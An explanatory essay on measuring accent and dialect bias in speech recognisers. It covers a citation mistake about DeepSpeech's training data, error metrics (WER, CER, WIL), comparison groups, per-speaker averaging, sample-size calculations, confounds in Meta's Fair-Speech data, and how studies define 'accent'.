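Markl and McNulty (2022), in *Language technology practitioners as language managers*, argue that decisions about training data lead to unequal error rates. Citing two papers, they write that Mozilla's DeepSpeech, "trained on their crowdsourced CommonVoice corpus", performs significantly worse for African American English and Indian English than for Mainstream US English. In one, Meyer and colleagues tested release 0.5.1, which Mozilla had trained without Common Voice. In the other, *Understanding Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition*, Martin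 and Tang (2020) tested release 0.6, which drew only about a tenth of its training data from Common Voice.

Martin and Tang used interviews with African Americans to compare how well DeepSpeech transcribed two uses of the word "be". It correctly transcribed 8% of habitual uses, as in "I be in my office by 7:30" (meaning the speaker is usually there by then), and 39% of ordinary uses, as in "he wanted to be a lawyer". This is good evidence that DeepSpeech handled one feature of African American English badly. But Martin and Tang also didn't compare African American speakers with another group, so their results don't measure a gap with Mainstream US English.

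The mistake about training data affects Markl and McNulty's argument. They contrast companies that train on customers' recordings with Mozilla, which collects recordings from volunteers, and conclude that both types of system are biased. A model trained without the volunteers' recordings can't show that systems trained on them are biased. The conclusion may still be right, because the recognisers that Hollands and colleagues trained on Common Voice had gaps of 8 and 14 points between first-language and second-language speakers.

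The mistake is easy to make because anyone who looked up DeepSpeech in 2022 would have found that Mozilla listed Common Voice among the training data for the last release.

Four other papers that cite the result don't repeat the mistake, though two have other problems. A year earlier, Markl and Lai, in *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition*, described the result accurately and noted that the US speakers' race and region were unknown. Rai and colleagues mention only that DeepSpeech did better on US English. *Global Performance Disparities Between English-Language Accents in Automatic Speech Recognition* lists the result among tests of commercial services, although DeepSpeech was free and open-source. *Hey ASR System! Why Aren't You More Inclusive?* (2022), a literature review, gives the right error measure and training data, but states that the model was "unbiased against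 accents" and then reports that it did worse on Indian accents.

Of the five papers, only the literature review identifies the 40.5% as a character error rate (CER). The other four don't call it a word error rate (WER), but readers could easily assume it is one, because most figures in this field are.

### Measures of error

Switching from WER to CER can make a gap look smaller in percentage points but larger as a ratio. In Prasad and Jyothi's test, the gap between Indian and US speakers was 28.7 points in WER and 20.7 in CER, but the Indian speakers' error rate was 2.4 times the US speakers' in WER and 2.9 times in CER. The ratio grew because WER was 1.9 times CER for the US speakers but only 1.6 times CER for the Indian speakers. *Accent Vector* (2026), which introduces a way to give synthetic voices an accent, reports a WER of 10.4% and a CER of 6.5% for synthetic Hindi-accented English,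 so WER is also 1.6 times CER there.

*Global Performance Disparities* uses a third measure, called word information lost (WIL):

WIL = 1 − H² / ((H + S + D) × (H + S + I))

H is the number of correct words, and S, D and I are the numbers of substitutions, deletions and insertions. WIL can't exceed 100%, which makes it easier to use in regressions, but it is often higher than WER for the same transcript. If a recogniser makes only substitutions, a WER of 5% corresponds to a WIL of about 10%, and a WER of 13% to a WIL of about 24%. The average gap between first-language and second-language speakers in that study was 14 points of WIL, which would be about 8 points of WER if most of the errors were substitutions.

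Percentage gaps can also confuse readers because they depend on which group's error rate is the denominator. If one group has a WER of 12% and another has 6%, the gap is 100% of the lower rate but 50% of the higher one. Veliche, Huang and colleagues (2024) divide by the higher rate in *Towards measuring fairness in speech recognition*. Their paper introduced Fair-Speech, Meta's collection of voice commands recorded by 593 people in the United States.

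Readers can check such percentages only if a paper also gives the error rates. Veliche and colleagues report that the gap between native and non-native speakers grew from 41% with Whisper small to 47% with Whisper large-v2. But their WERs for large-v2, 6.11% for native speakers and 3.78% for non-native speakers, give a gap of 38%. If those rates are correct, the gap shrank slightly with the larger model.

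### Transcripts and language models

The transcripts in Fair-Speech spell out numbers as people said them. If someone says "set a timer for twenty five minutes" and the recogniser writes "25", simple scoring counts two errors in seven words. Most studies use software to standardise both texts before scoring. If a study skips this step and the mismatches add three points to every group's WER, rates of 5% and 10% become 8% and 13%. The gap is still five points, but the ratio falls from 2.0 to 1.6.

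Reference transcripts contain mistakes too. An expert who checked 200 Fair-Speech transcripts found an error rate of 1.47%. That is large compared with Whisper large-v2's WER of 3.7% for Asian speakers, the ethnic group it recognised best.

Hesitations are another source of differences. Markl and Lai's 2021 paper examined 13 audio diaries from the Edinburgh area, transcribed by Google's commercial service. The service left out "uh" and "um", and these omissions count as errors if the reference transcript includes the words. It also made more mistakes near hesitations and repetitions, so people who seemed to be reading from notes had lower error rates. A gap measured on unscripted speech can therefore reflect differences in fluency as well as pronunciation.

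A language model can also add errors by replacing dialect grammar with more common wording. Martin and Tang suggest that this is why DeepSpeech and Google did badly on habitual "be". The difference remained after they adjusted for speech rate, background noise and the amount of context. But they didn't run DeepSpeech without its language model, which would have tested the explanation directly.

### The comparison group

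Javed and colleagues compared Svarah, their collection of Indian English speech, with two sets of recordings of other speakers. The ratios below are calculated from their WERs.

| Model | Svarah compared with native speakers in the Speech Accent Archive | Svarah compared with LibriSpeech |
|---|---|---|
| Whisper large | 4.5 times the errors | 2.7 times the errors |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 8.0 times the errors | 13.8 times the errors |

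The choice of comparison group can make either Whisper or wav2vec 2.0 look considerably worse. Whisper's gap looks much larger against the Archive, while wav2vec 2.0's looks much larger against LibriSpeech, partly because it was trained on LibriSpeech.

### Averaging by clip or by speaker

Suppose a test includes two people with the same accent. One recorded 90 clips and has a WER of 20%, and the other recorded 10 clips and has a WER of 60%. The average over all 100 clips is 24%, but the average of the two speakers is 40%. If the comparison group has a WER of 15%, the accent gap is 9 points when averaged over clips and 25 points when averaged over speakers.

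The average by clip describes the errors in that set of recordings. The average by speaker better estimates the errors a new speaker with the accent can expect, although two people are far too few for a good estimate. The difference matters for Common Voice, where a few volunteers may have recorded most of an accent's clips.

Some studies instead add up all the errors and divide by the total number of words, which gives long clips more weight. If a recogniser gets both words wrong in a two-word clip and none wrong in an 18-word clip, the average WER of the two clips is 50%, but the WER over all 20 words is 10%.

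Veliche and colleagues analysed the same transcripts in two ways. They calculated an overall WER for each group, and they also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between speakers:

log(expected errors in a clip) = log(words in the clip) + group effect + speaker effect

The speaker effect lets each person's rate differ from the group's usual rate. The table shows results for a recogniser that Meta trained on more than two million hours of video.

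| Comparison | Overall WERs | Ratio of overall WERs | Ratio from the statistical model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black and white speakers | 4.90% and 4.03% | 1.22 | 1.96 |
| Black and Hispanic speakers | 4.90% and 5.09% | 0.96 | 1.85 |
| Men and women | 5.75% and 3.82% | 1.51 | 1.39 |
| Non-native and native speakers | 4.71% and 4.66% | 1.01 | 0.82 |

Hispanic speakers had slightly more errors than Black speakers by overall WER, but Black speakers had nearly twice as many in the statistical model. Non-native speakers had about as many errors as native speakers by overall WER, but 18% fewer in the model.

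Veliche and colleagues don't explain these differences, but a few speakers with very high error rates could produce them. If nine people in a group have a WER of 3% and one has 60%, their average is 8.7%. That is higher than the average of a group in which everyone has 6%, even though most people in the first group have a lower WER. The statistical model uses logarithms, so one extreme speaker has much less influence on its estimate.

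Meta's results also show that how the gap is measured can affect conclusions about training data. Its smaller recogniser, trained on about 30,000 hours of transcribed video, had a WER of 14.21% for Black speakers and 6.29% for white speakers, a gap of 7.9 points. The larger recogniser, trained on much more data, had a gap of 0.9 points, but in the statistical model its error rate for Black speakers was still about twice the rate for white speakers.

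### How many speakers a comparison needs

*Responsible Benchmarking of Fairness for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Herron, Richard and colleagues, 2026) recommends calculating an error rate for each speaker before comparing groups. In their test of DeepSpeech, Meyer and colleagues instead treated every clip as independent, which made the result seem more certain than it was.

If each speaker counts once, the number of speakers needed in each group is

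n > 2 × (z_α + z_β)² × σ² / δ²

Here δ is the gap the researchers want to detect and σ is the standard deviation of error rates between speakers. The two z values set the reliability of the test. With the usual choices of 1.96 and 0.84, the test has a 5% chance of finding a gap where none exists and an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of size δ. Herron and colleagues take σ to be 15 points, based on Fair-Speech, and calculate that a 10-point gap requires about 35 speakers per group. (They call the test one-sided, but 35 is the figure for a two-sided test. A one-sided test would need about 28.)

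The number of speakers needed quadruples when the gap is half as large.

| Standard deviation between speakers | Speakers per group for a 10-point gap | Speakers per group for a 5-point gap |
|---|---|---|
| 15 points | 35 | 141 |
| 10 points | 16 | 63 |
| 5 points | 4 | 16 |

Many accent studies have fewer speakers than this. Svarah has about six speakers per first language, and L2-ARCTIC has four. The AppTek call-centre test had 13 Indian and 14 US speakers. If error rates varied as much between these speakers as in Fair-Speech, the test could reliably detect only gaps of about 16 points or more. But recent recognisers make fewer errors, so rates probably vary less between speakers, and smaller groups may be enough.

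Cámbara and colleagues tested an audiobook model on more than 300,000 clips, but only 33 of the speakers were Singaporean and 46 Malaysian. By Herron and colleagues' estimate, those groups are barely large enough to detect a 10-point gap with US speakers, which is about the largest the study found.

Recording more clips from each person reduces the variation in measured error rates only up to a point, because the speakers differ. Suppose speakers' true error rates have a standard deviation of 12 points, and the error rates on one person's clips have a standard deviation of 20 points. With one clip per person, the measured rates have a standard deviation of about 23 points. Ten clips each reduce it to about 14, and 100 clips each reduce it to about 12.

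A test with too few speakers can also miss a real gap. Tatman and Kasten (2017), in *Effects of Talker Dialect, Gender & Race on Accuracy*, found that the WER of Microsoft's Bing Speech varied across US dialects, but the differences weren't statistically reliable. The differences for YouTube's captions were. The test couldn't rule out chance for Bing, but Bing may still be less accurate for some dialects.

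### Fair-Speech and its non-native speakers

Herron and colleagues point out that studies disagree about basic questions, such as whether recognisers work better for men or women. They attribute much of this disagreement to how researchers choose and compare speakers. They advise checking that groups have similar recording quality and sentence difficulty, and comparing speakers who are alike in other respects. They also suggest merging groups that are too small to analyse and considering whether to leave out extreme speakers.

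Having every speaker read the same text isolates pronunciation, but it hides errors caused by dialect grammar. Narrower accent groups describe speakers more accurately but contain fewer of them.

They tested these methods on Fair-Speech with three models: the medium version of Whisper, a large wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned on LibriSpeech, and XLS-R (a multilingual relative of wav2vec 2.0) fine-tuned on the English part of Common Voice. They removed noisy recordings and speakers with extreme error rates, since some speakers had an average WER above 100%.

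| Characteristic | Comparing all speakers | Comparing speakers who match on the other characteristics |
|---|---|---|
| Age | More errors for people aged 31–45 | No significant difference |
| Gender | Many more errors for men | No significant difference |
| Ethnicity | More errors for Black speakers | More errors for Black speakers, fewer for white speakers |
| First language | Fewer errors than average for several non-native groups | Too few speakers to tell for many languages |

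Voices change little in middle age, so the higher error rate for people aged 31–45 than for those slightly older probably reflects other differences between the age groups. Similarly, men recorded far more of the Black speakers' clips than women did, which could explain much of the gender gap that Veliche and colleagues had attributed to women's more standard speech.

Non-native speakers seemed easier to recognise for a similar reason. When Herron and colleagues separated native English speakers by ethnicity, all three models made more errors on Black native speakers than on any other group. The models did not recognise other native speakers consistently better or worse than non-native speakers.

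Veliche and colleagues found that Whisper large-v2 had a WER of 6.1% for all native speakers, 3.8% for non-native speakers and 9.5% for Black speakers. If all the Black speakers were native English speakers and everyone's clips were about the same length, the WER for the other native speakers would be roughly 4.2%. Leaving out the Black speakers would then reduce the difference between native and non-native speakers from 2.3 points to 0.4.

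Fine-tuning on Common Voice therefore didn't prevent a gap for Black speakers. The experiment can't show whether fine-tuning reduced the gap, because the models also differed in their earlier training. Ethnicity is only a rough stand-in for accent, since many Black Americans don't speak African American English, and Fair-Speech doesn't record which speakers do.

Leaving out extreme speakers can also remove people whose speech the recogniser transcribes especially badly. In the Edinburgh diaries, the six Scottish speakers had WERs from 20.9% to 88.9%, with an average of 46.2%, compared with 41.1% for the five second-language speakers. Without the speaker at 88.9%, the Scottish average falls to 37.6%, below the second-language average. That speaker used many false starts and some Scots words, which are part of how people in the region talk. With groups this small, it is better to publish the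 results with and without the extreme speaker than to choose one.

### What researchers mean by "accent"

Researchers also need to decide who belongs in each accent group. In *Speaking of accent*, Prinos, Patwari and Power (2024) read 22 papers from 2022 on speech technology and accent or dialect. None defined either term. Ten grouped speakers by country or region, eight by whether they were native speakers, four by first language and two by race. Some used more than one method, and two didn't describe any groups.

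A Tamil speaker from Chennai could therefore be "Indian" in one study, "non-native" in another and "Tamil" in a third. These groups would have different error rates even if every study used the same recogniser and recordings.

Twenty of the papers treated one accent as the default, but only three named it. Six described some speakers as having no accent. If a paper reports that the error rate was five points higher for "accented" speech without naming the default, readers can't tell which accent that speech was compared with.

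Prinos and colleagues also looked at how the papers described listeners, since people who transcribe recordings may mishear accents they don't know. Thirteen papers didn't mention anyone listening to the speech, and only one described the accent background of people who labelled recordings. A transcriber's mistake can make a correct output count as an error, which would overstate the gap. If the recogniser makes the same mistake, its error isn't counted. Prinos and colleagues don't measure how often either happens. They recommend matching transcribers to accents they know well, and suggest that Common Voice could do this by asking volunteers which accents they understand.

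Their search didn't cover Interspeech, a major speech conference. In *Everyone has an accent* (2023), Markl and Lai examined 94 Interspeech papers from 2004 to 2022 that used the word "accented". In 28, "accented" referred to emphasis on a syllable or word. Of the other 66, 37 were about second-language speech, 15 were about first-language speech and 14 covered accents more generally. Only 12 named the accent in their title. Forty gave some detail about pronunciation or the people involved, while 19 just named the accents or the collections they used.

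Markl and Lai object to treating "accented speech" as one category, because second-language speakers differ widely even when they share a first language. They recommend describing the relevant pronunciations and social background, and suggest standard language tags as one option. The tag for Indian English, en-IN, would make studies easier to search and compare, but it wouldn't distinguish Hindi speakers from Tamil speakers or from people who grew up speaking English.

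### What a comparable study should report

Meyer and colleagues gave the DeepSpeech release, its training data, the error measure and the error rates, which is why later readers can check what others wrote about them. The most important omission was the number of speakers in each accent group. To compare accent gaps across studies, readers need to know:

- the exact release of the recogniser, its training data if known, and any language model or accent setting
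- the error rate for each group, whether it counts words or characters, and how the researchers standardised the transcripts
- how speakers got their accent labels, and which accent is the comparison group
- the number of speakers in each group, and whether a few of them recorded most of the clips
- whether the average gives equal weight to clips, words or speakers, with a margin of error that allows for repeated clips from the same person
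- what the speakers read or talked about, and how they recorded it
- who transcribed the recordings, and which accents they knew well
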